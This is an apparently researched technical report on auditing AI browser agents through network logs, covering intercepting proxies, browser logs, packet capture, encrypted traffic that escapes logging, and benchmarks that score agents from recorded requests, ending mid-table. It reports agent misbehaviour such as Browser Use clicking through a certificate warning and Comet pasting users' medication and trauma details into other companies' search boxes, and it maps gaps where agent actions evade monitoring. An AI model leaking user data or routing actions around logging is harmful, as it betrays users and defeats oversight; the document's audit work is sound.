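To do this, the proxy has to get past the browser's check of the site's certificate, a file that proves the site's identity. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate, and the browser shows a warning if it doesn't recognise the signer. The open-source program mitmproxy therefore includes its own certificate authority. According to mitmproxy's *About Certificates*, it creates the authority's keys the first time it runs. The operator then installs the authority's root certificate, which makes the browser accept any certificate the authority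 signs.

The documentation for mitmproxy explains what happens next. When the page with the expense claim saves its draft over a new connection, the steps are:

1. The browser sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which asks for a connection to the expense site.
2. The proxy replies that the connection is ready, although it hasn't contacted the site yet.
3. The browser starts to set up encryption and gives the name of the site it wants.
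4. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the site and reads the site's certificate.
5. The proxy creates a new certificate with the same names, signs it and gives it to the browser.
6. The browser accepts the certificate because the operator installed the root certificate.
7. The browser sends the draft. The proxy decrypts it, logs the amount of 1500, and encrypts it again for the site.

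The proxy reads the site's certificate before making its own because the CONNECT request may contain only an IP address, and because one certificate can cover several site names.

If the operator forgets to install the proxy's root certificate, the browser shows warnings that can change what an agent does. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on a shoe-shopping task in which one page had a certificate that no trusted authority had signed. Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Amazon's Nova Act refused to visit the page. Two other agents asked the user what to do, and Browser Use clicked through the warning to finish its task. Without the root certificate, the proxy could therefore change the session it is recording.

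An operator can also avoid the warnings by setting the browser to ignore certificate errors, but then the agent gets no warning when a site's certificate really is bad. Even with the root certificate installed, the browser receives only the proxy's certificate, so the proxy has to check the site's certificate.

### Sending each program's traffic through the proxy

Setting the browser to use the proxy doesn't necessarily route the agent software's traffic through it. mitmproxy's *Getting Started* notes that some operating systems have a global proxy setting, some browsers have their own, and other programs read theirs from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. A Python program that controls the browser may need its own proxy setting and may also keep a separate list of trusted certificate authorities.

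Coder's *TLS Interception* describes one solution, httpjail, which runs a chosen program and filters its web traffic. It sets environment variables that tell the program to trust httpjail's certificates, and leaves the rest of the computer unchanged. mitmproxy can also capture a chosen application's traffic without changing that application's proxy settings. This worked first on Windows and macOS, then on Linux from January 2025 (Hils, 2025, *Mitmproxy 12*). The application still has to trust mitmproxy's certificates.

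mitmproxy's *Protocols* lists support for HTTP/1, HTTP/2, WebSocket messages, ordinary DNS lookups, and other traffic sent over TCP or UDP. It also supports HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, in some of its modes. Chrome doesn't accept certificates from user-added authorities for HTTP/3, but as Jain and Hils (2024) explain in *Mitmproxy 11*, it can fall back to HTTP/2, which the proxy can read.

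### Requests that a tab's log would omit

A proxy log would include several requests from the earlier examples that a log of the agent's tab could omit. The browser prerendered the insurer's cancellation page in an invisible tab, but the request still crossed the network. If the proxy was still running, it would also log the order for 40 chairs, which a service worker sent after the chat page had closed.

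The proxy is also separate from the browser, so it can keep its log when the agent's program kills the browser. But it can't record an exit report that the page never sent.

Service workers cause fewer duplicate entries in a proxy log, because a request that a worker intercepts doesn't reach the proxy. If the browser loads a file from its cache without checking it with the server, the proxy records nothing, although the page received the data.

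### A comparison on 8,544 sites

In *Web Execution Bundles*, Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) compared a proxy's log with a record made inside a modified version of Chromium. They sent the browser's traffic through mitmproxy as it loaded popular sites, so both records covered the same visits. They converted the proxy's log to a HAR file. The browser's record listed what each page did, including its requests and the scripts that made them.

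Across 8,544 sites, the proxy's file contained 778,500 page requests and the browser's record 776,229, a difference of less than 0.3 percent. The researchers first removed other kinds of requests from the proxy's file:

| Requests in the proxy's file | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Page requests | 778,500 | 62.5% |
| Chromium's own requests | 449,511 | 36.1% |
| Preflights, which ask a server whether it allows a request from another site | 12,342 | 1.0% |
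| Initial redirects, such as from a site's mobile address to its main one | 2,819 | 0.2% |
| Requests to open a WebSocket | 1,455 | 0.1% |
| Reports that a page broke its site's content rules | 1,210 | 0.1% |

Chromium's own requests made up about 36 percent of the total (449,511 / 1,245,837). The share would probably be much lower in a long agent session, because each test started a new browser and loaded only one site. On average, the page made 91 requests and Chromium made about 53. If an agent opened 30 similar pages in one browser and Chromium made no further requests of its own, Chromium's share would fall to about 2 percent.

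Although the number of page requests differed only slightly between the two records, some requests appeared only in the browser's record. For example, when a page asks for an insecure address on a site that requires encryption, Chromium can redirect the request internally to the secure address, so the original request never reaches the proxy. The browser also sent some requests just before the test ended, and these could appear in only one of the records.

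The comparison also leaves out service workers. The researchers stopped sites from installing them because they couldn't reliably tell the workers' requests apart from the pages' requests. The results support using a proxy to count ordinary page requests, but they don't show how much service worker traffic a proxy would add in an agent session.

### What the browser sends for itself

Hantke and colleagues mention browser-internal traffic that includes downloads of spellchecking dictionaries as well as update checks. In a further test, the proxy's HAR files averaged 13.6 megabytes per site, compared with 8.2 megabytes for HAR files made inside the browser. The researchers attribute the difference to requests like these.

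Chrome uses Google's Safe Browsing service to detect dangerous sites. Depending on its settings, Chrome may compare an address with a downloaded list, send part of a coded version of the address to a server, or send the address itself. Six of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested showed no warning on a harmless page that Google lists for testing. The researchers looked at what the agents displayed and did not check whether the agents' browsers had contacted Safe Browsing. A proxy log could help show whether they had.

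Unlike update checks, requests for address-bar suggestions depend on what the agent types. Chrome can send the text to the user's search engine before the agent presses Enter. If an agent that controls the whole desktop pastes a client's name into the address bar by mistake, the search company may receive the name even if the agent deletes it at once. An agent that opens pages with a Playwright command doesn't use the address bar, so it doesn't trigger these requests.

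Account sync copies bookmarks, browsing history and other data between a user's devices through the browser maker's servers. It works only when the user is signed in to the browser, so a temporary profile normally sends none of this data. If an agent works in the user's everyday browser, sync can copy the agent's browsing history to the user's account.

### Recording browser traffic with NetLog

Chrome can record its own network activity without a proxy. According to Chromium's *NetLog*, the logging system comes with official versions of Chrome but is off by default. Microsoft Edge and other Chromium-based programs can produce the same kind of log. text/plain's *Analyzing Network Traffic Logs (NetLog json)* (2020) describes the file as a stream of JSON events, viewable in a separate program. One download can produce many events, such as an address lookup, a new connection and the request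 headers.

A person normally starts NetLog from the net-export page. Chromium's *How to capture a NetLog dump* warns that logging stops if this page's tab closes, so an agent that closes tabs it no longer needs could end the log by accident. Google's *Troubleshoot Chrome network issues* gives a command-line option, `--log-net-log`, that starts logging when the browser starts. This suits an agent better because it also records the requests that Chrome makes before anyone opens a page.

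NetLog needs no extra certificate and doesn't change how the browser connects to sites. By default, it removes private information but still shows which servers the browser contacted. A reviewer who wants to know whether a draft contained 1500 or 150 needs the payload, which NetLog records only with the "raw bytes" option. That option also records cookies and login credentials, so the resulting file could give someone else access to the user's accounts. NetLog covers only the browser, not agent software that runs separately.

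### The agent's messages to its model

Ukani and colleagues found that seven of the eight agents they studied worked only with models on a company's servers. The eighth, Browser Use, could also work with a model on the user's own computer. The researchers based this on documentation and other information from the developers, and did not intercept the agents' messages to their models.

A proxy that covers the agent's software can log these messages, including any screenshots. They can fill gaps in a screen recording. Suppose that in the expense claim, where the recording missed the wrong amount, the agent also took its own screenshot after typing. A proxy log of both connections could then contain:

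| Time | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 s | Model provider to agent's program | Instruction to type 1500 |
| 6.0 s | Agent's program to model provider | Screenshot with 1500 in the field |
| 7.8 s | Browser to expense site | Draft with 1500 |
| 8.4 s | Model provider to agent's program | Instruction to delete the last character |
| 10.5 s | Browser to expense site | Draft with 150 |

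A reviewer could see from this log that the model chose the wrong amount and corrected it 3.3 seconds later, after the site had already received the wrong amount. A log of the browser alone would contain the two drafts but not the model's instructions.

*AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that uses this kind of traffic to check whether agents follow privacy policies. It captures the messages that an agent on the user's computer exchanges with its model and any outside tools, then reconstructs the order of prompts, tool calls and responses. The tool identifies the model's messages by model providers' known server addresses, so an agent that uses an unfamiliar or private server may need extra setup.

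Vekaria and colleagues used mitmproxy to study ten AI assistants. Nine sent requests to their makers' servers, which then contacted a model, but the proxy recorded only the requests to the makers' servers. Harpa and Copilot (an extension unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot) kept the user's full chat history in the browser and sent it with every new question. A log of one session can therefore contain text from earlier sessions, and the user may not have asked every question in it that day.

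Some assistants also cause requests that never pass through the user's proxy. When the researchers asked Perplexity's extension to summarise a page, it sent the page's address to Perplexity, whose server then downloaded the page. The user's proxy would log the message to Perplexity but not the server's request to the site.

A proxy on the user's computer misses more traffic when an agent runs its browser in the cloud, as ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase's Director did when Ukani and colleagues tested them. The proxy can record the user's conversation with the service, but the cloud browser's requests to websites don't pass through the user's computer. Only someone who controls the cloud browser or its network connection can set up a proxy to record those requests.

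When the log covers both the model's messages and the browser's requests, a reviewer has to check who received each piece of text. Roh and colleagues tested three commercial agents on shopping tasks. Comet sometimes pasted large parts of the user's conversation, including details of medication and trauma, into other companies' search boxes, but ChatGPT Atlas and Brave's agent did not. Searching the log for the name of a medicine could find a match for all three agents, because each needs to send the task to its model. Only a match in a request to a shop would show that the agent had shared the name with that shop.

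### Which tab or script sent a request?

The requests a proxy receives don't identify the tab or script that sent them. For the expense claim, Chrome's HAR file included the `saveDraft` function, which suggested that the request came from autosave. The proxy's log would not include that function, and a request from a save button could look identical.

Some headers help identify what sent a request. The Referer header can contain the address of the page that made the request, though a site can tell the browser to shorten or omit it. Even a complete Referer header usually identifies the page, not the script that sent the request. If three advertising companies have scripts on a newsletter page, the header is the same whichever one sent the user's email address. The Origin header was more useful to Vekaria and colleagues because it contained the extension's ID when an extension's background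 code made the request.

That method doesn't identify everything an extension does. MaxAI, another assistant in the study, inserted a script from the analytics company Mixpanel into the pages users visited. The script's requests come from the page, so a reviewer could easily blame the website for tracking that the extension had added.

Hantke and colleagues showed how much information a proxy lacks by tracing requests to Google Tag Manager, a service that sites use to load other companies' scripts. They found 12,564 requests from 4,642 sites. The record inside the browser attributed 5,130 of them to script elements that Google Tag Manager had added, and 4,342 to script elements from the site. Another 736 third parties had added such elements. A proxy can log all of these requests, but anyone reading the log would have to guess most of their causes from headers and timing.

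An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by using separate proxies. Vekaria and colleagues started a new copy of mitmproxy and a new browser profile for each experiment, so every log belonged to a known test. In an agent session, the operator could use one copy for the browser and another for the agent's program. The logs would then show which one sent a screenshot or a draft, although two tabs in the same browser would still share a log.

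## What do both logs miss because of encryption or routing?

Some traffic in an agent's session can bypass both the HTTP archive and the proxy log. A page's script can also encrypt data before TLS does, which leaves an unreadable payload in the log. Once a site's server has the data, the server can forward it without involving the browser. When a log lacks readable payloads, a list of connections can still show which servers the agent's computer contacted.

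### What a connection reveals without decryption

An undecrypted recording of network traffic contains each server's IP address, the timing and volume of the messages, and often the server's host name, such as newsletter.example. The browser usually looks up the name through the domain name system (DNS), traditionally without encryption. It then repeats the name in the ClientHello, its first message to the server, because one server may host many sites. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted.

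In the expense claim, an observer might notice two small uploads 2.7 seconds apart, the second about one byte shorter. That fits a change from 1500 to 150, but also many other edits.

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in a restricted environment, keeps a connection-level log. According to NVIDIA's *How do I get a real-time audit log of every network request* (2026), each entry contains the host, the port, the program that requested the connection, and whether NemoClaw allowed it, NemoClaw denied it or an operator approved it. In the newsletter example, such a log could show that the browser contacted an advertising company, but not that it sent the user's email address.

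The program's name separates the browser's connections from those of other software, which a shared proxy log may not do, but it doesn't identify a tab or a script. One connection can also carry many requests, so a single entry for the expense site could cover both the wrong amount and the correction.

### Hidden host names

Encrypted DNS hides lookups from anyone watching the network, though not from the company that answers them. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the host name in the browser's first message:

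1. The site's hosting provider publishes an encryption key in DNS.
2. The browser looks up the site and receives the key.
3. The browser encrypts a ClientHello that contains the site's real name.
4. It puts this inside an outer ClientHello that contains only a general name, such as cloudflare-ech.com.
5. The provider decrypts the inner message and connects the browser to the right site.

With ECH, an observer learns which provider the browser contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. ECH needs encrypted DNS to be effective, because an unencrypted lookup in step 2 would reveal the site's name. It also does little to hide a site that has its own IP address. Even when many sites share an address, an observer may be able to guess the site from the timing and size of the packets, according to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026).

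Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) became an internet standard in March 2026. Firefox and the Chromium-based browsers support it, while Safari has it off by default. Few servers support it. *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, by Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, found ECH on 8.2 percent of 13.4 million domains in February 2025. Cloudflare ran 99.99 percent of the domains with ECH.

Actual use of ECH is lower still. In *A Browser's Perspective*, Mansfeld and Inden (2026) reported in July that Firefox used ECH in about 0.3 percent of TLS handshakes, which set up encrypted connections, and in 1.4 percent of HTTP/3 connections. Hajda and colleagues estimated that about one in five Firefox users used it on a given day in 2025. The figures are compatible because a user who opens hundreds of connections in a day is counted if only one uses ECH. A connection log made in 2026 should therefore still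 contain most host names.

The exceptions can mislead a reviewer. A log that takes host names from the ClientHello would list cloudflare-ech.com, a site the agent never visited. Hajda and colleagues found google.com used as the general name for sites on Amazon's servers in Tokyo. An ECH field doesn't prove that the browser hid a name, because browsers routinely include a dummy field. Of the 150,778 domains in a browser test, 5,207 (3.5 percent) used ECH for the main address but not for subdomains such as "www" or "api", so connections to those subdomains revealed the site.

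A browser-side log isn't affected, because the browser has the real hostname. The DevTools Protocol can also report whether a connection used ECH, but not whether the DNS lookup was encrypted.

An intercepting proxy can still work with sites that use ECH. According to Rescorla and colleagues, a proxy that doesn't support ECH responds as if the browser had asked for the general name. A browser that trusts the proxy's certificate for that name can try again without ECH. Otherwise the connection may fail. Organisations that manage their own browsers may be able to turn ECH off by policy.

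### Connections the proxy can't open or never receives

A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only certain certificates or keys for a server, regardless of which authorities the computer trusts. It rejects the proxy's substitute certificate and refuses to connect. The proxy may log the host name and a failed attempt. An operator can let the connection through without decrypting it, so the program keeps working, but the log then lacks the payload.

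Chrome and Firefox normally skip pinning checks for certificate authorities that the computer's owner has installed, so pinning is more of a problem with mobile apps and separate agent software than with web pages. A browser-side log includes a page's requests to a pinned server, but not pinned connections that the agent's program makes outside the browser.

HTTP/3 can bypass a proxy when an operator redirects only TCP traffic at the network level, because it runs over QUIC, which uses UDP, while earlier versions of HTTP use TCP. A browser with an ordinary proxy setting normally still sends its page requests to the proxy. Mansfeld and Inden report that HTTP/3 accounts for about 17 percent of Firefox's desktop page loads and, citing Cloudflare's figures, closer to 30 percent of individual requests.

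In Firefox's test version, for about 84 percent of the connections that were offered HTTP/3, the offer came only from an earlier connection over an older version of HTTP. A proxy that missed HTTP/3's UDP traffic could therefore log the agent's first requests to a site but not its later ones, even though the agent was still using the site. A browser-side log would include the later requests too, because it records requests over any version of HTTP.

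Some prefetches travel through a relay run by the browser's maker, which hides the user's IP address from the site. The connection to the site is encrypted inside the connection to the relay, so a proxy may record that the browser contacted the relay but cannot read the page. Chrome may also skip these prefetches if the browser already uses another proxy, so adding a proxy to record the session can change its traffic. A browser-side log can include the prefetch if the logging tool is attached to the page that requested it.

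WebRTC traffic can be missing from both logs. Pages use WebRTC to exchange audio, video and data directly with other browsers, mostly over UDP, so a web proxy doesn't normally receive the traffic. *Bridges to Self* (Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chrome's Network panel doesn't show this traffic either. It appears only on a separate diagnostic page, chrome://webrtc-internals. If an agent sent a file to a support worker over a WebRTC connection, neither a HAR file nor a proxy log would normally contain the file.

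### Meta, Yandex and messages that stay on the phone

A web page can send messages to other programs on the same device through the name localhost or an address such as 127.0.0.1. Browsers connect to these addresses directly by default, so a proxy usually misses the messages. Vlummens and colleagues found that Meta and Yandex, a Russian internet company, had used such messages to link people's web browsing to their phone apps.

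Meta's version used the Meta Pixel, an advertising script on millions of sites, and the Facebook and Instagram apps for Android:

1. The app ran in the background and listened for messages from the phone's browser.
2. The user opened a page with the Meta Pixel, and the script sent the page's address and a cookie's value to Facebook over the internet.
3. The script put the same cookie value into a WebRTC message and sent it to 127.0.0.1.
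4. The app read the value and sent it to Meta's servers, which could then connect the page visit to the user's account.

A HAR file would contain the request in step 2, which looks like ordinary advertising traffic, but not the message in step 3. It would also lack the request in step 4, because the app sent it, not the browser. A proxy that covered the whole phone could receive that request, but the researchers had to modify apps' code at runtime to get past certificate pinning.

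Meta first used ordinary web requests to localhost. In September 2024, web developers noticed these requests and asked about them on Meta's forums, but got no answer. Meta moved to WebRTC in November, and the complaints stopped. The researchers suspect this was because the messages no longer appeared in Chrome's Network panel. A reviewer who compared logs from before and after the change could have wrongly concluded that the practice had ended.

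In April 2025, Vlummens and colleagues used a browser in the United States that imitated an Android phone to visit the 100,000 most popular sites. On 17,368 of them, a script used WebRTC to contact localhost, and Meta was responsible for 99.2 percent of these cases. Rejecting cookies would probably not have prevented much of this traffic. When the researchers revisited the sites with localhost traffic and left the consent banners alone, Meta's script still contacted localhost on 78.2 percent of the sites where it had done so before.

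Yandex had sent web requests to localhost since 2017. Some went to yandexmetrica.com, a domain that pointed to 127.0.0.1. In a browser-side log, those requests look like they went to a remote server unless the reviewer checks the IP address, which a HAR file can include. Yandex's apps also waited about three days before they started listening, so a short test on a new phone would probably have missed the exchange.

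Both companies stopped on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings. IMDEA Networks, a research institute that co-led the work, said Chrome and DuckDuckGo had already shipped fixes. Since October 2025, browsers have begun asking for permission before a site can contact the local device or network. An agent may have to answer that prompt itself. The researchers also found two routes that the permission did not cover.

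The scripts probably affected few agents, because they sent these messages only in Android browsers. But desktop pages contact localhost for other reasons. The sign-in company Okta uses it during authentication, and some anti-fraud scripts check it for signs that someone is controlling the computer remotely, as an agent may be doing.

### Packet capture with exported keys

A packet capture is a third way to record a session's traffic. It copies the data crossing the computer's network connections, whatever program sent it, and can include QUIC and messages to localhost. Most of this data is encrypted, but Chrome, Firefox and many other programs can save their connection keys to a file, which an analysis program such as Wireshark can use to decrypt their traffic.

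According to *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), each line of the file contains the type of secret, a 64-digit code that identifies the connection, and the secret itself. The program adds lines as it creates the secrets.

Because the browser connects to the real server and receives the real certificate, the operator doesn't need to install a root certificate, and certificate pinning causes no problem. A capture of Meta's WebRTC messages wouldn't have needed keys, because messages of that type are unencrypted.

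The method works only for programs that can export their keys, which may exclude the agent's own software. The capture should begin before the browser opens its connections, because the key file doesn't record which encryption method the browser and server agreed on, and a reviewer may need the opening messages to use the keys. Like a proxy log, a decrypted capture doesn't identify which tab or script made a request.

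The key file is also dangerous to keep. Anyone who has both it and the capture can read the recorded passwords and cookies, and may be able to insert data into a connection that is still open. Thomson and colleagues say the format is for systems where TLS protects only test data and must not be used in production. An operator can therefore log keys while an agent rehearses a task with invented accounts, but not while it works in its user's bank account.

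### Searching a log for a planted email address

Even after a tool removes TLS, the text an agent typed may not appear in the log as plain text. A script may have encoded, hashed or compressed it first. To find out whether a page sent an email address, a tester can have the agent type a known address and then search the log for that address in several forms:

| Form | Text to search for |
|---|---|
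| Plain text | `test@example.com` |
| URL encoding | `test%40example.com` |
| Base64 | `dGVzdEBleGFtcGxlLmNvbQ==` |
| SHA-256 hash | `973dfe463ec85785f5f95af5ba3906eedb2d931c24e69824a89ea65dba4e813b` |

A real test should use an address that nobody has used elsewhere. Sample addresses like this one appear in the code of many pages, so a match might have nothing to do with the agent.

A search for the Base64 text finds the address only if the script encoded it alone or at certain positions in a longer text. If the script encodes `{"email":"test@example.com"}`, for example, the result is `eyJlbWFpbCI6InRlc3RAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20ifQ==`, which doesn't contain the Base64 text from the table. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, and the ten characters before the address change how its letters are grouped. Decoding any Base64 in the log and searching the result for the plain-text address is therefore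 safer.

Compressed data needs the same treatment, because the compressed form of an address depends on the text around it. A proxy's copy may work better than a HAR file from Chrome, which can garble compressed data.

A hash can't be decoded, so the tester has to hash the planted address and compare the results. The hashes match only if the tester and the script hashed exactly the same text, because a capital letter or a space at the end produces a different hash. Companies that match people by hashed addresses usually convert the address to lower case and remove spaces before hashing it.

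Munir and colleagues searched for 15 kinds of hash and checksum, eight encodings and six kinds of compression, as well as combinations such as compression followed by Base64. That search would miss a salted hash.

A salt is extra text that a script combines with the data before hashing it. If the script puts "k7" in front of the planted address, it hashes `k7test@example.com`, and the resulting 64 digits look nothing like those in the table, so the tester's search finds no match. The company can still recognise the address if it adds the same salt each time.

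Guessing a long salt is not feasible, because 16 random bytes have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. But the salt has to be in the browser when the script uses it, so if the log includes the page's scripts and the servers' responses, a reviewer may be able to find the salt there and repeat the calculation.

A tester can also repeat the visit with other addresses. If a value in a request changes with the address and changes back when the tester reuses the first one, the script probably derived the value from the address. This test doesn't work if the script uses a new random salt each time.

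### Payloads encrypted a second time

Some software encrypts a message before the browser adds TLS. On Android, Yandex's apps encrypted a device's identifiers and passed the result to the script on the page, which forwarded it to Yandex's servers. A proxy could log that request without revealing the identifiers. Vlummens and colleagues read them by intercepting the data inside the app just before it was encrypted.

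A page's script can also encrypt form data with a company's public key. Only the company's private key can decrypt the data, so saving the script doesn't help recover it, as it might with a salted hash. A browser modified to log what scripts read, or what they pass to encryption functions, could record the text before it is encrypted, but an ordinary HAR file doesn't.

Oblivious HTTP adds a layer of encryption so that no single company learns both who sent a request and what it contains. The browser encrypts the request for the company that will answer it and sends it through a relay run by a different company. The relay sees the browser's IP address but can't read the request, while the company that answers can read the request but doesn't learn the IP address. An intercepting proxy can remove the TLS between the browser and the relay, but the request inside is still encrypted.

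Chrome uses Oblivious HTTP for some Safe Browsing checks. A HAR file normally omits this browser-internal traffic. The proxy log can show when Chrome contacted the relay and how much data it sent, but not which page it was checking.

### What the site's server passes on

No log made on the agent's side can show what a site does with data it has received. If the newsletter page autosaves the user's address, the site's server can send it to an advertising company over a separate connection. Even a fully decrypted packet capture from the agent's side would show the request to the newsletter site but not the transfer to the advertising company.

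Some sites routinely send data to trackers through server-side tagging, in which the page reports to a server under the site's own domain and that server passes the data to other companies. Hajda and colleagues found trackers at subdomains named "gtm" and "sst", which suggest this arrangement. A reviewer who counts third parties by domain would mistake these reports for the site's own traffic.

If the agent typed a planted email address on only one site, unsolicited email to that address can provide evidence from outside the logs. Server-to-server forwarding could explain some of the emails that Munir and colleagues couldn't trace to a keystroke listener. But an email doesn't show which companies handled the address along the way, and a company can hold an address for years without writing to it. In the EU, a user can ask a site who received their personal data, but the answer depends on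 what the site has recorded.

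## Can a network log show what the agent did?

A complete network log can prove that the browser sent certain data to a certain server, but not, by itself, that the agent caused the request, because page timers, third-party scripts and the browser itself also send requests. Two benchmarks that use network evidence to judge AI agents have run into this problem.

### Scoring an agent from its HAR file

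WebArena tests web agents on 812 tasks, which testers run on their own copies of sites including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. *WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited every task and replaced unreliable checks. With the one agent tested, the new version produced about 11 percent fewer false negatives, where a check fails an agent that did the task correctly.

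The software company ServiceNow publishes the revised benchmark. According to its *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the company's tool can score a finished session from the agent's final answer and a HAR file, without running the sites again. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 of its tasks.

Every task includes a check of the agent's final answer. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something usually include a check of the network traffic too. This check looks for a request with the expected address, method, posted data and status code. By default, the address must match exactly, the method must be GET, the status must be 200, and only the most recent match counts, according to ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator*.

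To separate page loads from other traffic, the benchmark uses two headers that browsers add to requests. Sec-Fetch-Dest describes what the browser will use the response for, and Sec-Fetch-Mode describes how it made the request. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives this rule:

| Sec-Fetch-Dest | Sec-Fetch-Mode | Method | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| document | navigate | GET | A navigation |
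| document | navigate | POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE | A change |

The rule excludes images, scripts and most tracking. Taken literally, it also excludes any form that a script submits in the background, because the browser doesn't load a new page for it. The software may apply the rule less strictly. In one of ServiceNow's examples, the expected "navigation" has the header X-Requested-With: XMLHttpRequest, which scripts add to background requests.

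The rule also doesn't distinguish navigations caused by the agent from those caused by the page. If a page sends the browser to another address after ten seconds, the request has the same two headers as one from a clicked link. A third header, Sec-Fetch-User, marks navigations that follow a click or key press, but the rule doesn't use it.

It is unclear whether the rule would count prefetched pages as navigations, and ServiceNow's documentation doesn't mention them. A prerendered page loads in full in a hidden tab, so its request may well have both headers. Whether an ordinary prefetch counts may depend on the browser and the prefetch method, so a tester should log one to check.

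If prefetches do match, an agent could pass after only resting its pointer on the right link. It could also fail after reaching the right page, if the browser then prefetched another page and the check looked only at the last navigation. Ignoring requests with a Sec-Purpose header would prevent either error, but could also remove a page that the agent later opened. The risk is lower on WebArena's fixed copies than on live sites, which can start prefetching at any time.

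ServiceNow says its network checks can't verify a page's appearance, its text, the state of its scripts, or content that loads after the page first appears. The last limit comes more from this evaluator than from network logs in general, since late-loading content usually arrives in its own request.

### Blocking the final request

In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food or applying to rent a flat, across 144 live websites. To avoid placing real orders, they blocked one request per task. A person first completed each task and noted the address, method and required data of the request that would make it final. When an agent's browser tried to send a matching request, the software saved a copy and stopped the original. It let all other traffic through.

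The block worked in all 153 human runs and stopped no ordinary page loads. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a safeguard for these tasks, not for browsing in general. They excluded tasks in which an earlier step makes an irreversible change, because blocking the last request would not prevent that change. A tester who uses the method on another site has to check for such steps first.

They also examined the traffic they had let through. It contained 177,687 requests with the methods POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE, which can change data on a server:

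| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Third-party tracking and advertising | 57.1% |
| Bot checks by content delivery networks, and GraphQL queries that only read data | 41.5% |
| Logging in | 0.7% |
| Shopping carts and session settings | 0.2% |
| Form validation | 0.2% |
| Requests containing words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

That is 129 to 145 requests per run, depending on whether the total includes the human runs. A POST request in a log is therefore poor evidence that the agent changed anything. Zhang and colleagues inspected the 464 requests in the last row by hand. They found checkout proposals, payment forms loading and previews of quotes, but nothing that irreversibly completed a task. This does not show whether the requests disclosed the user's data, which a preview of a quote may well do.

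Even a match with the annotated request can be misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying skincare products from the shop Soko Glam. The recording ends while the agent is typing the street address, and it never clicked the button to continue. The check still found a match, because the checkout page had sent a "Proposal" request with the address, city and phone number empty. Zhang and colleagues present the run as an agent's failure to take the last step. But their software ends a run when it intercepts the final request, so the false match may have stopped the agent before it could finish.

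For this reason, a language model scores each agent run by comparing the whole record, including video, screenshots and the agent's messages, with the human run, rather than using the intercepted request alone. Based on the published success rates, the model passed 215 of the 1,224 agent runs, but only 111 runs triggered an interception, so at least 104 passed without one. The scoring rules allow this in some cases, for example when a site requires phone verification before the last step.

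A request can also have a matching address but lack the data it needs to succeed. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled a cart on the delivery service DoorDash and concluded, "Both items are correct." The request that ClawBench treated as final lacked the cart's ID, so it couldn't have placed the order. ClawBench detected the missing ID by checking the payload. It can't check whether a shop would have accepted a complete request, because the block prevents the shop from answering.

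### A result without the expected request

An agent can also complete a task without sending the request that a reviewer expects. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Baya, which writes a complete Python program for the task before it contacts the live site. The program can use only operations that the researchers prepared in advance. Many of these contact the site's server through its API, an interface for programs, and others operate a separate browser out of sight.

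To check that an agent created a forum post, WebArena Verified may look for the form's POST request and a reply with status 302, which redirects the browser to another page. Baya can create the same post without sending that request from the browser under test. The check would then mark the task as failed even though the post exists.

Chow and colleagues therefore judged Baya by its results. They checked the information it returned or the state of the site afterwards. Where a task was to reach a certain page, they asked for text that appeared only on that page. By these measures, Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 tasks, compared with 55.1 percent for an agent that used only a browser. (The browser agent could also earn credit from the network check.)

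The same gap can appear outside a benchmark. If an agent has both a browser and API access to its user's account, it could leave a form unsubmitted in the browser and send the same data through the API. The logs must cover every program the agent could have used before a missing request can prove that it didn't send the data.

Chow and colleagues left out tasks they considered impossible to evaluate, such as drafting a message without submitting it. The result of such a task is difficult to check because the correct result is that nothing happens. But users do give agents such instructions, and a network log is one of the few ways to check whether an agent followed them.

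### A quote form that the agent must not submit

Quote forms are a good test because they ask for a lot of personal data and often react before anyone submits them. In one ClawBench run, the model Qwen 3.5 went through about forty screens on Insurify, a car insurance site. The final request contained the invented user's contact details and information about their home, vehicle and driving.

The following session is invented and simpler. A tester asks an agent to fill in a car insurance form and leave it unsubmitted for the user to check. The tester records the browser's requests in a HAR file. One proxy logs the browser's traffic and another logs traffic from the agent's program. The form asks for a postcode, annual mileage, an email address and a phone number. The postcode is real, because the site rejects unknown ones. The mileage is 11873, and the email address and phone number belong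 to the tester, who uses them nowhere else.

The agent's program records these actions, in seconds after 10:00:

- 0.0: opens the form.
- 6.0 to 6.5: fills in the postcode, presses Tab and fills in the mileage.
- 15.0 to 15.7: fills in the email address and phone number, pressing Tab after each.
- 24.0: moves the pointer to a "Privacy notice" link.
- 36.0: reports that it has not submitted the form. The program then closes the tab.

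It also takes four screenshots, at 2.0, 7.0, 16.0 and 24.5 seconds. The combined logs, shortened to twelve requests, look like this:

| No. | Time | Method and address | Initiator | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | GET quotes.example/car | Other | None |
| 2 | 0.6 | GET tags.example/t.js | The page's HTML | None |
| 3 | 6.3 | GET quotes.example/address | `findAddress` in form.js | Postcode |
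| 4 | 8.5 | POST quotes.example/draft | `saveDraft` in form.js | Postcode, mileage |
| 5 | 15.3 | POST tags.example/e | t.js | A 64-digit code |
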